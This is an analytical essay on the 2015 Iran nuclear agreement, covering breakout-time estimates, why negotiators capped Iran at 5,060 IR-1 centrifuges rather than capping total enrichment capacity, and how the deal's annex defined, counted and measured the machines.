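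Other assessments agreed with the official figure. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, from late 2015, gave a breakout time of one year under the deal's limits. The Trump administration disagreed with its predecessor about the deal, but its director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, presented a similar assessment in January 2019, while Iran was still complying.

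### The stock as stored work

In the table, the permitted stock shortens Iran's breakout time by only two and a half months because the deal kept the stock small. The 300 kg of gas contains 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would have to make most of the bomb material from natural uranium.

Before the deal, Iran could have used only enriched uranium as feed. In 2015, according to *Uranium*, it had about 7.6 tonnes of low enriched uranium hexafluoride, enough that it could have discarded the waste once its uranium-235 concentration fell to that of natural uranium. Making a significant quantity would then have taken about 1.24 tonnes of gas enriched to 3.67% and 1,460 SWU, compared with 5,360 SWU when starting from natural uranium.

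The 9,852 IR-1s that were enriching at Natanz and Fordow could have done that in two months at 0.9 SWU each. With every installed machine working, including the IR-2m, it would have taken less than one month. Another Washington Institute analysis, written when about half of Iran's IR-1s were idle, estimated three months with the working machines and four to six weeks with all of them. The official estimate of two to three months fits the working machines better, but *Uranium* says it assumes Iran uses every installed machine. If so, the estimate must allow for considerable delay or poor performance. Colin Kahl, Vice President Joe Biden's national security adviser, also gave the official range at a forum, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Better Deal to Find White House Advisor Claims*. He added that Iran could cut it to a month if it abandoned the agreed terms.

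A one-year breakout time required limits on both the machines and the stock. By the same idealised arithmetic, breakout would have taken 3.8 months with 5,060 IR-1s and the old stock, and six months with 9,852 machines and a 300 kg stock. Negotiators could loosen one limit if they tightened the other. An earlier calculation by the Institute reached one year with 6,000 IR-1s and 500 kg of gas.

The 300 kg limit on the stock is the harder of the two to maintain. Albright expected 5,000 IR-1s to produce about 100 kg of gas enriched to 3.67% every month, a third of the limit, so Iran would have to keep diluting or selling the gas, or stop production. In the idealised calculation, each extra 100 kg shortens breakout by about 25 days. Albright estimated that a few hundred kilograms over the limit would shorten it by "a few to several months", and that accumulating more than about 1,200 kg could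 bring it below six months. In its July 2015 analysis *Iran Deal*, the Bipartisan Policy Center thought the stock would probably exceed 300 kg at times anyway, because Iran would need to collect enough to export in commercial quantities.

A critical essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) had made this objection early in 2015, before the final terms were known. Iran would have to install more centrifuges to shorten breakout under a tight limit on machines, but under a limit on the uranium stockpile it would only have to stop giving up uranium, which it could blame on an accident at a conversion plant or a shipping delay.

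If Iran did this for six months and built up 900 kg, the remaining breakout time would fall to 6.7 months. The total time would be no shorter, since the same machines would have done the same work, but Iran would have done much of it during what looked like a dispute about exports. Inspectors would still see the stock growing. Albright argued that governments should treat any excess as a violation, because Iran could always stop producing.

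### The stored IR-2m machines

All of the one-year estimates assume that the surplus machines stay in storage. Iran did not have to destroy them, and they included 1,008 advanced IR-2m machines from the main plant. At the Institute's rating of 3.7 SWU a year each, these could do about 3,730 SWU a year, or 82% of the capacity of all 5,060 IR-1s at 0.9 SWU each. If Iran could have switched on the IR-2ms at once, the idealised breakout time would have fallen from 11.6 months to 6.4.

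Iran would first have had to reinstall the centrifuges it had removed. In his August testimony, Albright assumed that it would put back two cascades a month, beginning with the IR-2m. He counted about 1,200 of these machines, which would include the cascade at the pilot plant, and rated each at 4 SWU, with a range of 3 to 5. On these assumptions, breakout would take about six to seven months, or nine to ten if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s at the same rate. Given the uncertainties, Albright did not consider a fall to nine or ten months very significant, but he thought that six or seven months contradicted the claim of a one-year breakout time. Two weeks later, the Institute published an estimate of seven months.

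The idealised calculation supports this. If Iran adds two IR-2m cascades at the end of each of the first three months, at 3.7 SWU per machine, the 5,060 IR-1s and 1,008 IR-2m machines together reach the required 4,420 SWU after 7.3 months. The result depends heavily on reinstalling the advanced machines first, because Iran can reinstall only two cascades of either type a month, and an IR-2m cascade does about four times the work of an IR-1 cascade.

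Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, had told the committee that Iran would need two to three years to reinstall everything it had dismantled. Albright calculated that this meant two to three cascades a month, no slower than the rate he had used. Iran would spend most of that time reinstalling IR-1s. Nearly all the IR-2m machines would fit in six or seven cascades, which Iran could install within about three months at that rate.

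Possible technical problems are a better reason to doubt the seven-month figure. Iran had enriched uranium with only one IR-2m cascade, at the pilot plant. Albright acknowledged that nobody could be sure how quickly Iran could install the machines or whether they would start enriching without further delay. He judged that Iran would take the risk because it would gain so much speed. The number of machines was also uncertain, and some experts speculated that Iran had made as many as 3,000.

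The conditions of storage could also slow Iran down. Albright (2014) said in *Testimony of David Albright before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* that negotiators were reportedly trying to make reinstallation difficult and slow, but that it was hard in practice to ensure that rebuilding took six to twelve months. The Bipartisan Policy Center complained that the final deal would leave the spare machines "only feet away" from where Iran would reinstall them. The Belfer Center's *Iran’s Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks* reports that Salehi claimed in July 2016 that Iran could restore its old enrichment capacity within 45 days. He was warning the other parties to keep their side of the deal, so he had reason to exaggerate. Even so, Moniz's figure of two to three years is more than ten times as long.

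Supporters of the deal also replied that inspectors would notice Iran reinstalling centrifuges, however quickly it could do so. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* argues that Iran could not quickly expand its capacity "without prompt detection". *Uranium* likewise considers Iran unlikely to risk a swift international reaction for a single bomb. Inspectors monitoring the stored machines would have a good chance of seeing Iran remove them, but early detection would not lengthen the breakout time. If the Institute was right, governments that detected the attempt on the first day would have had about seven months to respond instead of twelve.

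Senator Robert Menendez thought the difference was decisive. In remarks reported by The Tower, he said that six or seven months was too short for sanctions to work and would leave a future president to choose between accepting a nuclear-armed Iran and attacking it. The problem grew once Iran had built more advanced centrifuges. According to JNS's *Report Iran Accelerated Its Deployment of Advanced Centrifuges*, the Institute later warned that a revived deal would not maintain a 12-month breakout time if Iran stored those machines instead of destroying them.

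The count of 5,060 centrifuges therefore supports the claim of a one-year breakout time only for the machines Iran was allowed to run. The breakout time for all the machines it owned depended on how fast it could reinstall the rest and which models they were.

### Whether one bomb is the right measure

FPRI's essay rejected breakout time as a measure. Secretary of State John Kerry had promised to extend it from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year", which FPRI called nominal breakout time. The essay argued that Iran would gain little from one bomb's worth of uranium, because a test would use it up and without a test nobody could be confident that the design worked. FPRI thought Iran would want enough for at least two weapons and perhaps more than three. In the idealised calculation, a second significant quantity takes another 14 months, because the first uses up the enriched stock and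 the centrifuges have to start from natural uranium.

The Arms Control Association also thinks that Iran would be very unlikely to break out for a single bomb, but it concludes that the one-year figure understates the deal's protection, because Iran would need longer to make several bombs and inspectors would have more chances to catch it. From the same premise, FPRI concluded that Iran had never been as close to a usable weapon as the "two months" estimate implied, and that the United States had conceded too much out of fear of it.

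Analysts also disagreed about how much time would be useful. FPRI argued that the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb the enrichment plants, and that extra months would help only if Iran could be persuaded to stop halfway. JINSA worried that a year would be too short once governments had spent part of it arguing over whether Iran had cheated. Rademaker, in *Testimony by Stephen Rademaker to the House Foreign Relations Committee*, noted that experts disputed the one-year claim but accepted it for the sake of argument. He objected that the benefit would last only 10 to 15 years.

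Iran Watch calculates that a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, each providing 4 SWU a year, could enrich enough natural uranium for one weapon in four months, assuming a weapon requires about 4,000 SWU. With the same requirement, 3,000 IR-1s at 0.8 SWU a year each would take 20 months.

A breakout time also does not show whether a government intends to build a bomb. By June 2020, after Iran had exceeded several of the deal's limits, estimates had fallen to between three and six months, but the Arms Control Association saw no sign that Iran had decided to make a weapon. The estimates varied this much partly because Iran was by then also enriching with several hundred advanced centrifuges, whose output analysts knew less well.

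## Why negotiators capped 5,060 IR-1 machines and not total capacity

The negotiators could have reached a one-year breakout time by capping separative capacity instead of counting IR-1 machines. Iranian officials asked for such a cap in 2014, and some Western analysts expected one. The negotiators could also have capped the number of centrifuges without naming a model, which would have been the simplest rule to write.

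### Three limits with the same number

If the deal had capped Natanz at 5,060 centrifuges of any model, Iran could have replaced every IR-1 with an IR-6. An IR-6 in a full cascade had an estimated capacity of 6.5 SWU a year as of 2016. At that rate, the plant's capacity would have been about 32,900 SWU a year, seven times that of 5,060 IR-1s.

Under a cap of 5,060 SWU a year, Iran could have run about 780 IR-6s, 1,370 IR-2ms or 5,600 IR-1s. The deal instead limited Iran to 5,060 machines, all IR-1s, which together could produce 4,554 SWU a year at 0.9 SWU each.

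The table applies the idealised breakout calculation to all three, with a 300 kg stock and 4,420 SWU still to do.

| Limit | Machines running | Capacity (SWU a year) | Breakout time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,060 machines of any model | 5,060 IR-6 | 32,890 | 1.6 |
| 5,060 SWU a year | 778 IR-6 | 5,060 | 10.5 |
| 5,060 IR-1 machines only | 5,060 IR-1 | 4,554 | 11.6 |

Iran had far fewer than 5,060 IR-6s in 2015, so the first row describes a danger for later years. But a model-neutral count would have started to fail immediately, because Iran already owned 1,008 IR-2m machines. By replacing the same number of IR-1s with them, it could have raised its capacity to about 7,400 SWU a year and cut its breakout time to 7.2 months while staying within the limit.

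The other two limits give breakout times only a month apart as long as Iran complies, but they differ more in how fast Iran could exceed them. Suppose Iran installs two cascades of 174 machines a month, roughly the rate Albright assumed in 2015. Each IR-6 cascade adds about 1,130 SWU a year, and each IR-1 cascade adds 157. A plant that started with 778 IR-6s and had more in reserve would produce enough for a bomb in 5.3 months. A plant that started with 5,060 IR-1s and added only IR-1s would take 9.1 months. Under the actual deal, Iran could also install its stored IR-2m machines, which would shorten that to 7.3 months.

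### The argument over SWU in 2014

Salehi made the case for SWU in public on 8 July 2014, twelve days before the first deadline for a final deal, saying that Iran defined its enrichment needs in SWU and not by the number of machines. The day before, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had put the country's eventual need at 190,000 SWU, which CNAS's *Iran's Highly Enriched Bargaining Chip* (2014) called a ten- to twentyfold increase.

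Some Western observers welcomed the switch to measuring capacity in SWU. Ploughshares Fund's *Iran Negotiations* (2014), a digest of that week's news, cites a Bloomberg report that negotiators were starting to use SWU and that this could support a long-term deal. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations was glad that Salehi had brought the standard technical measure into the debate, but warned negotiators against "boxing themselves in" by giving numbers in public.

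There was a good technical case for setting the limit in SWU, because both breakout time, which worried the six powers, and the production of reactor fuel, which Iran said it needed, depend on capacity. A limit in SWU would also have let Iran replace its inefficient IR-1s. The Arms Control Association's *Final Phase P5+1/Iran Nuclear Negotiations* predicted that the two sides would probably limit overall capacity because Iran regarded research on better centrifuges as a necessary part of any deal, and a capacity limit would have allowed that research to continue under inspection.

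A month before Salehi spoke, a group of four at Princeton had proposed a similar plan. The group included Hossein Mousavian, a former spokesman for Iran's nuclear negotiators. *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program* (Glaser, Mian and colleagues, 2014) set out two stages. In the first, lasting about five years, Iran would replace its IR-1s with IR-2ms while keeping its operating capacity at roughly the existing 7,000 to 10,000 SWU a year. The group assumed that an IR-2m did five times the work of an IR-1, so about 2,000 IR-2ms could replace the 10,000 IR-1s then running.

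Iran could meanwhile develop still better models and make their parts, but would store the parts under IAEA supervision and assemble only enough machines for tests. The group estimated that assembling 1,000 machines and fitting the pipes would take at least six months, so even parts for 10,000 would not shorten breakout much. The second stage would begin when Iran's contract for Russian reactor fuel ran out in 2021. Fuelling the Bushehr power reactor would take about 100,000 SWU a year. That would require at least 100,000 IR-1s, twice as many as the halls at Natanz could hold, or about 10,000 machines of 10 SWU each. The group hoped to put the 10-SWU machines in a plant owned by several countries.

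*Princeton experts propose possible solution on Iran centrifuges* (Slavin, 2014) reports that the plan reached both Iranian and American negotiators. Robert Einhorn, who had recently left the American team, told Slavin that it was "not a promising basis for a deal". He objected to the second stage because it accepted Iran's claim that it needed to fuel Bushehr itself, which would require enough capacity to give Iran a very short breakout time. He was objecting to the future size of the programme, so his objection would have applied equally if the group had counted machines.

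The first stage had a weakness too. Even without a stock of enriched gas, a plant with a capacity of 7,000 to 10,000 SWU a year could make one significant quantity in six to nine months. Iran would also have learned to run IR-2ms on an industrial scale. As Glaser and his colleagues acknowledged, more efficient machines make a secret plant easier to equip because it needs fewer of them.

Eric Edelman and Dennis Ross, two former American ambassadors, made the main case against SWU that September. In *Separative Work Units (SWU) and a Final Deal with Iran*, a brief for JINSA, they accepted that SWU was the better measure of current output and breakout time but argued that it was a weaker limit on what Iran could do. Under a limit on output alone, Iran would not have to dismantle anything and might still be able to expand and upgrade its plants. It could comply fully and remain "a flip of the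 switch away" from racing to a bomb.

Under a cap on total capacity of 5,060 SWU a year, Iran could have kept every machine installed at Natanz and Fordow and left most of them idle. It would still have had about 20,000 SWU a year available. With all of those machines running, the idealised breakout time would have been 2.6 months, a quarter of the time at 5,060 SWU a year.

Much also depended on how Iran limited its output. According to FPRI, Iran first offered to spin its centrifuges more slowly. In Dirac's formula, a centrifuge's theoretical output depends on the fourth power of its rotor speed, so slowing the rotor by only 16% would halve the output, and Iran could undo this by speeding the rotor up again. American officials suggested limiting the uranium gas fed into the machines. FPRI argued that the breakout time would then depend on how quickly Iran could make more gas, and that neither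 method was as reliable as dismantling the centrifuges.

Edelman and Ross's objection is strongest if "capacity" means the output of running machines. Estimates of Iran's capacity in 2014 differed widely because some analysts counted only running machines and others counted everything installed. The Princeton group's estimate of 7,000 to 10,000 SWU covered the operating IR-1s, while King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) gave about 24,000 for all installed machines. A cap of 5,060 SWU on installed capacity would have forced Iran to remove most of its centrifuges. Edelman and Ross allowed for something like this, since they were criticising a SWU limit without limits on the number and type of machines.

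Once those further limits are in place, though, a separate SWU cap adds little. It would mainly restrict improvements to the machines Iran was allowed to keep. If Iran raised the output of its IR-1s from 0.9 to 1.3 SWU a year each, 5,060 of them could produce about 6,600 SWU a year without exceeding a limit on their number. Because of this kind of uncertainty, Heinonen and Henderson argued for limiting total capacity as well in their Washington Institute analysis.

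Borger (2014), in *A compromise proposal for nuclear talks with Iran*, quotes an article in which Jeffrey Lewis called limits on the number, capability or operation of Iran's centrifuges "a fool's errand". Lewis expected Iran to build any bomb at a secret site, so he wanted the six powers to bargain for better inspections instead. Borger replied that if Iran had a large capacity and a short breakout time, even an innocent failure in monitoring could set off a crisis. Inspectors' warnings are useful only if there is time to act on them, which is an argument for limiting capacity by some measure.

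### From 1,500 machines to 5,060

In 2005, according to Albright and Stricker in *Centrifuges*, Iran offered Britain, France and Germany a temporary cap of 3,000 IR-1s on the way to 50,000. The Europeans refused to allow any enrichment.

The interim agreement of November 2013 said that Iran's enrichment programme should match its "practical needs" but did not define them. The six powers saw little need for enrichment, because Iran already had enough fuel for its research reactor in Tehran and Russia supplied the fuel for Bushehr. *Iran's Claims About Its Practical Needs for Uranium Enrichment*, by Kimball and Davenport, cites an unnamed Iranian official who told Reuters that Iran needed at least 100,000 IR-1s for each power plant. Laurent Fabius, then the French foreign minister, recalls in IRIS's *La genèse de l'accord du 14 juillet 2015 sur le nucléaire iranien* (2016) that his Iranian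 counterpart, Mohammad Javad Zarif, insisted from the beginning that there would be no "roll-back" of the programme. In March 2014 the Iranians still read the limits in the interim agreement as limits on expansion.

The United States initially sought a far lower limit. According to HeraldNet's *US, Iran discussing nuclear talks compromise*, an Associated Press report from February 2015, Washington had demanded a year earlier that Iran run fewer than 2,000 centrifuges. FPRI puts the first American proposal at 1,500. Albright and Stricker expected a cap of 2,000 to 4,000 IR-1s, which they associated with a breakout time of six to twelve months.

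The reported numbers rose that autumn. *Iran Claims Major U.S. Concession Over Centrifuges in Nuclear Talks* (Cohen, 2014) reports that in October an Iranian member of parliament said Abbas Araghchi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, had told him the Americans were coming to accept 4,000 centrifuges. *Hitting the Sweet Spot*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put the range under discussion at about 4,000 to 5,000. By late November, diplomats had told the Associated Press that the six powers would accept up to 4,500. Early in 2015, FPRI collected reports of figures from 4,000 to 6,500, the highest from anonymous Israeli officials. The outline published in April set the number of machines enriching uranium at 5,060.

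People with a stake in the outcome leaked most of these numbers. The member of parliament reported an American concession secondhand, and the Israeli government opposed the deal. The overall rise is still clear, and at first glance it looks like a large American retreat.

The limit on Iran's stock of enriched uranium accounts for much of the difference between the demand for fewer than 2,000 machines and the cap of 5,060. With its stock of several tonnes, Iran would have needed only about 1,460 SWU to make a significant quantity, which about 1,620 IR-1s could have supplied in a year. With the stock cut to 300 kg, it would need 4,420 SWU, or about 4,910 machines running for a year. By this measure, a limit of 1,500 machines with a large stock is almost equivalent to a limit of 5,060 with a small one. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, but the Associated Press report also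 linked the demand for fewer than 2,000 machines to a breakout time of a year or more.

A change in the American approach made such a trade easier. Fabius writes that from September 2014 the Americans clearly aimed at a breakout time and no longer at a number of centrifuges that matched Iran's practical needs. Iran had rejected the idea of breakout itself. When a French expert pressed his Iranian counterpart for an estimate in April 2014, the Iranian said that breakout would take four years with the existing programme, while American officials were talking about two to three months.

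Eizenstat writes in *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal* that by the end of 2014 Kerry had convinced Zarif that the United States would not sign a deal with less than a year of breakout time. Salehi and Moniz then joined the talks to settle the technical details. Wendy Sherman, the lead American negotiator below Kerry, compared those details to a Rubik's cube in an interview for The World's *Things That Go Boom* (2019). The number of centrifuges, the level of enrichment and the choice of sites to close all depended on one another. In March 2015, officials told reporters they were considering several technical options, each designed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. considers letting Iran use bunker* (2015).

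Weeks before the outline, two diplomats told the Associated Press that, under one option, Iran might keep most of its nearly 10,000 operating centrifuges if it changed their piping so that they produced less. To give a breakout time of one year with a 300 kg stock, the 9,852 machines would have had to average 0.45 SWU a year each, half their usual output. Experts warned that Iran could restore lost output faster than it could replace removed machines. The AP also reported that changing the pipes back might take months and that inspectors would quickly notice. Even so, once Iran had restored the old piping, its breakout time would have been about six months, with no additional centrifuges installed.

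### Thirty cascades

The final number looks oddly precise for the result of a political bargain, but it follows from the size of Iran's cascades. Sixteen cascades of 164 machines and 14 cascades of 174 make

16 × 164 + 14 × 174 = 2,624 + 2,436 = 5,060

The only way to reach 5,060 machines with cascades of 164 and 174 is to use 16 of the smaller size and 14 of the larger. Twenty-nine cascades hold at most 5,046 machines and 31 hold at least 5,084, so there must be 30. Thirty of the smaller cascades hold 4,920 machines, which is 140 too few, and replacing one with a larger cascade adds 10, so 14 must be the larger size.

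IAEA data, including the 30 cascades that inspectors found at Natanz, are consistent with this. Lewis, citing an IAEA report of May 2015, lists 24 cascades of 164 machines and 66 of 174 at the plant, which matches the agency's count of 15,420 IR-1s. His note on the 5,060 machines gives 14 of the smaller cascades and 16 of the larger ones. That would make 5,080, so he seems to have swapped 14 and 16.

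The 54 cascades enriching uranium before the deal held 9,156 machines, which works out to 24 cascades of 164 and 30 of 174. Iran could therefore reach 5,060 by keeping 30 of these cascades as they were. Iran Watch cites a later IAEA figure of 6,084 IR-1s planned for 36 cascades in 2021. That equals 18 cascades of each size, which supports the two sizes but doesn't confirm how many of each Iran kept in 2016. The 1,044 machines at Fordow also fit, as six cascades of 174.

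The most likely explanation is that the negotiators agreed on 30 cascades and that 5,060 was the number of machines in the ones Iran kept. At 0.9 SWU per machine, a one-year breakout time allows about 4,910 machines, so 30 cascades was a round number close to that limit.

### Reasons for naming the IR-1

Participants were most open about wanting to keep newer models out of production. Fabius demanded in November 2013 that Iran make new centrifuges only to replace broken ones. A few weeks later, Iran announced that it was putting an advanced centrifuge, later known as the IR-8, in the pilot plant at Natanz. By Fabius's account for IRIS, all six powers considered this a breach of the interim agreement, and it helped to delay the agreement's start until January. An informal agreement finally allowed the machine to stay as long as Iran did not connect it to a supply of uranium. After this dispute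 over a single machine, the six powers were unlikely to accept a limit that let Iran fill a hall with them.

A 2015 Carnegie Endowment commentary, published after the April outline, treated limits on enrichment capacity and constraints on research into advanced centrifuges as separate gains. Carnegie's president at the time, William Burns, had led the secret American talks with Iran. A SWU cap would have secured only the first gain. Naming the IR-1 also secured part of the second, because Iran could not use its better machines for production, even in smaller numbers.

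The cap on IR-1 machines also suited both sides' priorities as Araghchi had described them in 2013. He told the six powers that Iran had to keep developing its technology but recognised that their main concern was its production of enriched uranium. The deal let Iran produce enriched uranium with its old machines and test some of its new ones.

There is also good, though less direct, evidence that Iran wanted a large number of machines for political reasons. The Associated Press reported that Iran had offered in 2014 to reduce its output if it could keep most of its centrifuges running. The offer makes sense only if the number of machines had value apart from their output. Zarif had ruled out a roll-back, and he could defend keeping thousands of working centrifuges more easily than a few hundred.

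The IR-1 was the least productive model, so capping IR-1s gave Iran the largest number of machines for a given breakout time. About 1,230 IR-2ms or 700 IR-6s would have supplied the same 4,554 SWU a year as the 5,060 IR-1s. However, Iran's leaders had moved the public debate to SWU in July 2014, so they evidently thought supporters at home would accept a measure other than the number of machines. Even then, Khamenei explained SWU in terms of machines, telling his audience that the 10,000 SWU the other side wanted was equivalent to 10,000 of the older centrifuges Iran already had.

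The American side also had a domestic audience. FPRI quotes Gary Samore, who coordinated arms control policy in the White House during Obama's first term, as saying that the administration needed a one-year breakout time "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". This explains the one-year target better than the choice to count machines, since a cap on separative work units (SWU) could have produced the same breakout time.

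The remaining reasons are inferences by analysts or follow from the technical record. One is that outsiders knew more about the IR-1's output than about any other model's. Estimates such as the 0.8 SWU that Voûte and Lincy use drew on years of IAEA reports. This knowledge made estimates of breakout time only somewhat more precise. Ratings between 0.7 and 1.0 SWU give 5,060 IR-1s a breakout time of 10.5 to 15 months. If the deal had instead allowed 1,230 IR-2ms, Albright's range of 3 to 5 SWU for that model would have given 8.6 to 14.4 months.

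Counting machines also meant the parties didn't have to agree on a rating for the IR-1, which is probably the strongest of the inferred reasons. Heinonen and Henderson report, citing the Institute for Science and International Security, that the United States rated the IR-1 at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year and Iran rated it at 0.66. Under a cap of 5,060 SWU a year, Iran could have claimed about 7,670 machines, while the United States would have allowed between 5,060 and 5,620. A limit of 5,060 IR-1s let each government keep its own rating and still agree on whether Iran was complying.

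Negotiators would have had difficulty agreeing on the rating. Eizenstat writes that the American breakout calculations often relied on intelligence that the United States could not share, which caused friction with the Iranians. Fabius recalls that French experts came close to the American and German results for breakout time but differed sharply from the British, whose estimates seemed to him to follow political aims. Counting machines kept these disagreements out of the rule that inspectors had to apply, although they still affected the claim of a one-year breakout time.

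Machines are also easier to check than output, because an inspector can count centrifuges without knowing how well they work. To verify a SWU cap, inspectors would have to calculate output from the uranium the plant had processed, as outside analysts did for Natanz, and any product they missed would distort the result. But the deal also limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which inspectors had to measure anyway, so a SWU cap would have been harder to monitor but not impossible. Neither kind of cap would have limited machines that inspectors didn't know about, and Heinonen warned in 2014 that Iran might have thousands of undeclared IR-2m centrifuges, or the parts to make them.

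The parties did consider capacity for the years after the ten-year limit. During the same negotiations, Iran drew up an enrichment plan that provided for replacing IR-1s with newer machines in those years on the basis of capacity. The six powers approved the plan, according to the Institute for Science and International Security.

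## How the limit was written and how inspectors counted machines

A limit of 5,060 IR-1s alone would have been easy to evade. Iran could have left its surplus machines in place with the gas pipes still connected, built a new hall at another site, or fitted a better rotor into an IR-1 casing. Most of the enrichment clauses in the deal's technical annex block moves like these. The parties did not publish a reason for each clause, but the purpose is usually clear from the wording.

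### The wording of the cap

Paragraph 27 limits Iran's enrichment capacity at Natanz to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. The text that the EEAS published requires the machines to be "in no more than 30 cascades in their current configurations in currently operating units".

The limit on cascades mattered even though the machines were also capped. Without it, Iran could have spread the 5,060 machines across all 90 IR-1 cascades at Natanz, about 56 in each. That would have left more than 10,000 empty places already connected to the gas supply, which Iran could have filled to break out. The phrase "current configurations" barred Iran from rearranging the pipes to suit higher enrichment. The official one-year breakout estimate depended on this restriction because it assumed cascades laid out for reactor fuel.

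Other clauses deal with machines outside the cap and with ways of enriching uranium that would not have counted towards it.

| Paragraph | Rule | Duration | What Iran could otherwise have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Remove surplus machines and their pipework and store them | monitored for 15 years | Leave them in place, switched off |
| 30 | Let the IAEA confirm that a machine has failed before removing it | not stated | Swap weak machines for better ones |
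| 31 | Install centrifuges only at the agreed places and for the agreed purposes | 15 years | Open another hall, for research or for other elements |
| 43 | Get approval before building a prototype of a new model | 10 years | Introduce a model that the deal does not name |
| 61 | Make centrifuges and parts only for permitted needs | not stated | Build up machines for later use |
| 73 | Get approval for enrichment work with foreign partners | 15 years | Move the work abroad |
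| 81 | Separate uranium isotopes only with gas centrifuges | 10 years | Switch to another method, such as lasers |

The annex also barred Iran from accumulating enriched uranium in its tests of advanced centrifuges, which kept those models out of production.

Under paragraph 29, Iran had to remove the pipes, valves and pressure sensors of the surplus cascades at Natanz, along with the frequency inverters that power the centrifuge motors. Everything went into Hall B of the same plant. In the wing of Fordow that it had to empty, Iran also had to remove the electrical cabling, control cabinets, vacuum pumps and the blocks on which the centrifuges stood. Paragraph 29 does not mention cabling, cabinets or mounting blocks at Natanz, so Iran could apparently leave them in place. This gives some support to the critics who thought Iran could reinstall machines at Natanz faster than Moniz claimed,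 though it does not show how much faster.

The deal had to let Iran replace broken centrifuges without letting it upgrade the plant. Iran could replace a failed IR-1 with a stored IR-1, but not with an IR-2m. The IAEA first had to confirm that the machine had failed. Without that rule, Iran could have declared any machine broken and exchanged its weakest IR-1s for the best of about 12,000 surplus ones in storage, since IR-1s do not all perform equally well.

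Paragraph 62 barred Iran from making new spares to build up a surplus. Iran had to use the stored machines first, and could make IR-1s again only if the stock fell to 500. Even then, it could make no more each month than the average number that crashed in a month, and it could not take the stock above 500. If installed, 500 machines would fill about three cascades and add a tenth to the plant's capacity.

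### What counts as an IR-1

A rule that names a model needs to define it. If Iran had kept the IR-1's casing but fitted a stronger rotor, it might have spun at 485 metres a second, like the Pakistani P-2, instead of about 320. The theoretical limit on each machine's output would then have been between 2.3 and 5.3 times as high, but an inspector counting casings would still have found 5,060 machines.

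Paragraph 54 called for an agreed template describing each of Iran's eight centrifuge models, and paragraph 55 called for an agreed procedure for measuring the performance of the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4. The parties had to complete both documents before the deal took effect. They did so through the Joint Commission, which settled questions of implementation. Its versions are dated 14 January 2016, two days before the deadline.

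The commission's rules, published by the European External Action Service, kept its work confidential unless it decided otherwise. The template and the procedure became public only in December 2016, when the EU asked the IAEA on the commission's behalf to circulate eight documents. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016) contains them, and a ninth followed in January 2017. Iran's foreign ministry also put the decisions on its website. According to IRNA (2016), the Iranian state news agency, the ministry wanted to prevent "baseless reports" in the Western media.

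The template has nine entries. The published copy is blank because Iran gave its figures only to the IAEA and the commission, but Voûte and Lincy give public estimates for most of the IR-1 entries. Bellows are the flexible joints between rotor tubes, and their number in the table below follows from the IR-1's four tubes.

| Entry | IR-1, public estimate | Tolerance for other models |
|---|---|---|
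| Length of the assembled rotor | 180 cm | ±5% |
| Inner diameter of the rotor tubes | about 10.5 cm | ±2% |
| Height of the casing | about 210 cm, including the base | ±10% |
| Outer diameter of the casing | 20 cm | ±5% |
| Material of the tubes | aluminium alloy | none given |
| Number of bellows | 3 | none given |
| Material of the bellows | maraging steel, a very strong alloy | none given |
| Estimated output | about 0.8 SWU a year | none given |
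| Length of each tube | 40 cm | entry for the IR-1 only |

None of the IR-1 entries had a tolerance. According to the explanatory note that the IAEA circulated with the template, this was because the IR-1 was a proven model built to precise specifications. The tolerances for the other models are large enough to affect output. A rotor 5% longer and 2% wider, turning at the same rate, would have a theoretical maximum separative capacity about 14% higher. With the same tolerances for the IR-1, the gain across the whole plant could have equaled the output of almost 700 extra machines.

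The template omits rotor speed, although speed affects output more than any of the dimensions. It restricts speed indirectly through the rotor material, whose strength and density determine how fast the rotor can spin before it breaks. Iran had to give each material's technical specifications or the manufacturer's name for it, and the IAEA had to check them. Iran could make rotor tubes only from material that inspectors had checked and kept under watch. Inspectors were to check imported material abroad and seal it until it reached a monitored store in Iran. They could sample material that Iran made itself.

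Iran could change an entry only after giving the commission full information and obtaining its approval. Counting IR-1s thus relied on a confidential description of the machine and on inspections of the metal used to make it.

### Measuring output

Paragraph 55 treats the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4 alike, but the procedure the commission adopted treats the IR-1 differently. The European External Action Service's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016) puts the IR-1 at 1.0 SWU a year "based on historic experience" and does not provide for measuring it. That figure is the top of the range the United States had reportedly used, and well above Iran's reported 0.66. The parties could agree on it more easily because it had no effect in the first ten years of the deal. They meant to use the ratings to calculate capacity in years 11 to 13, once Iran had begun to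 install newer machines.

Iran was to measure the IR-2m and IR-4 in full cascades, under IAEA supervision, at the beginning of year 11 and then every eight months. The IAEA would pick a cascade at random. Iran would feed it natural uranium hexafluoride at a constant rate for nine hours, so that the flow could settle, and then collect all the product and waste for three hours. Iran and the IAEA would both weigh the samples, and each would analyse half of the material. The rating would be

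SWU per machine per year = (31,557,600 / tn) × [P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)]

where t is the measuring time in seconds, n is the number of centrifuges and 31,557,600 is the number of seconds in a year. The expression in brackets is the usual formula for separative work. This is the back-calculation that outside analysts had made for Natanz, but with a known number of working machines and no product lost in cold traps.

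The quantities are small. A cascade of 164 IR-2m machines at 3.7 SWU a year each would do about 0.2 SWU in three hours, enough to produce about 45 grams of uranium enriched to 3.67%.

Iran would choose the normal settings for the cascade, so it could influence the result. A low rating would let it install more machines after year ten, which gave it a reason to declare settings at which the machines performed poorly. As safeguards, inspectors would check that every centrifuge was running, and the cascade had to have the layout that Iran used for production. Iran also had to repeat the test with the feed rate 15% above and 15% below normal, which would probably expose a badly chosen rate. But only the two measurements at the normal rate counted towards the final figure.

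### From the plant floor to the quarterly report

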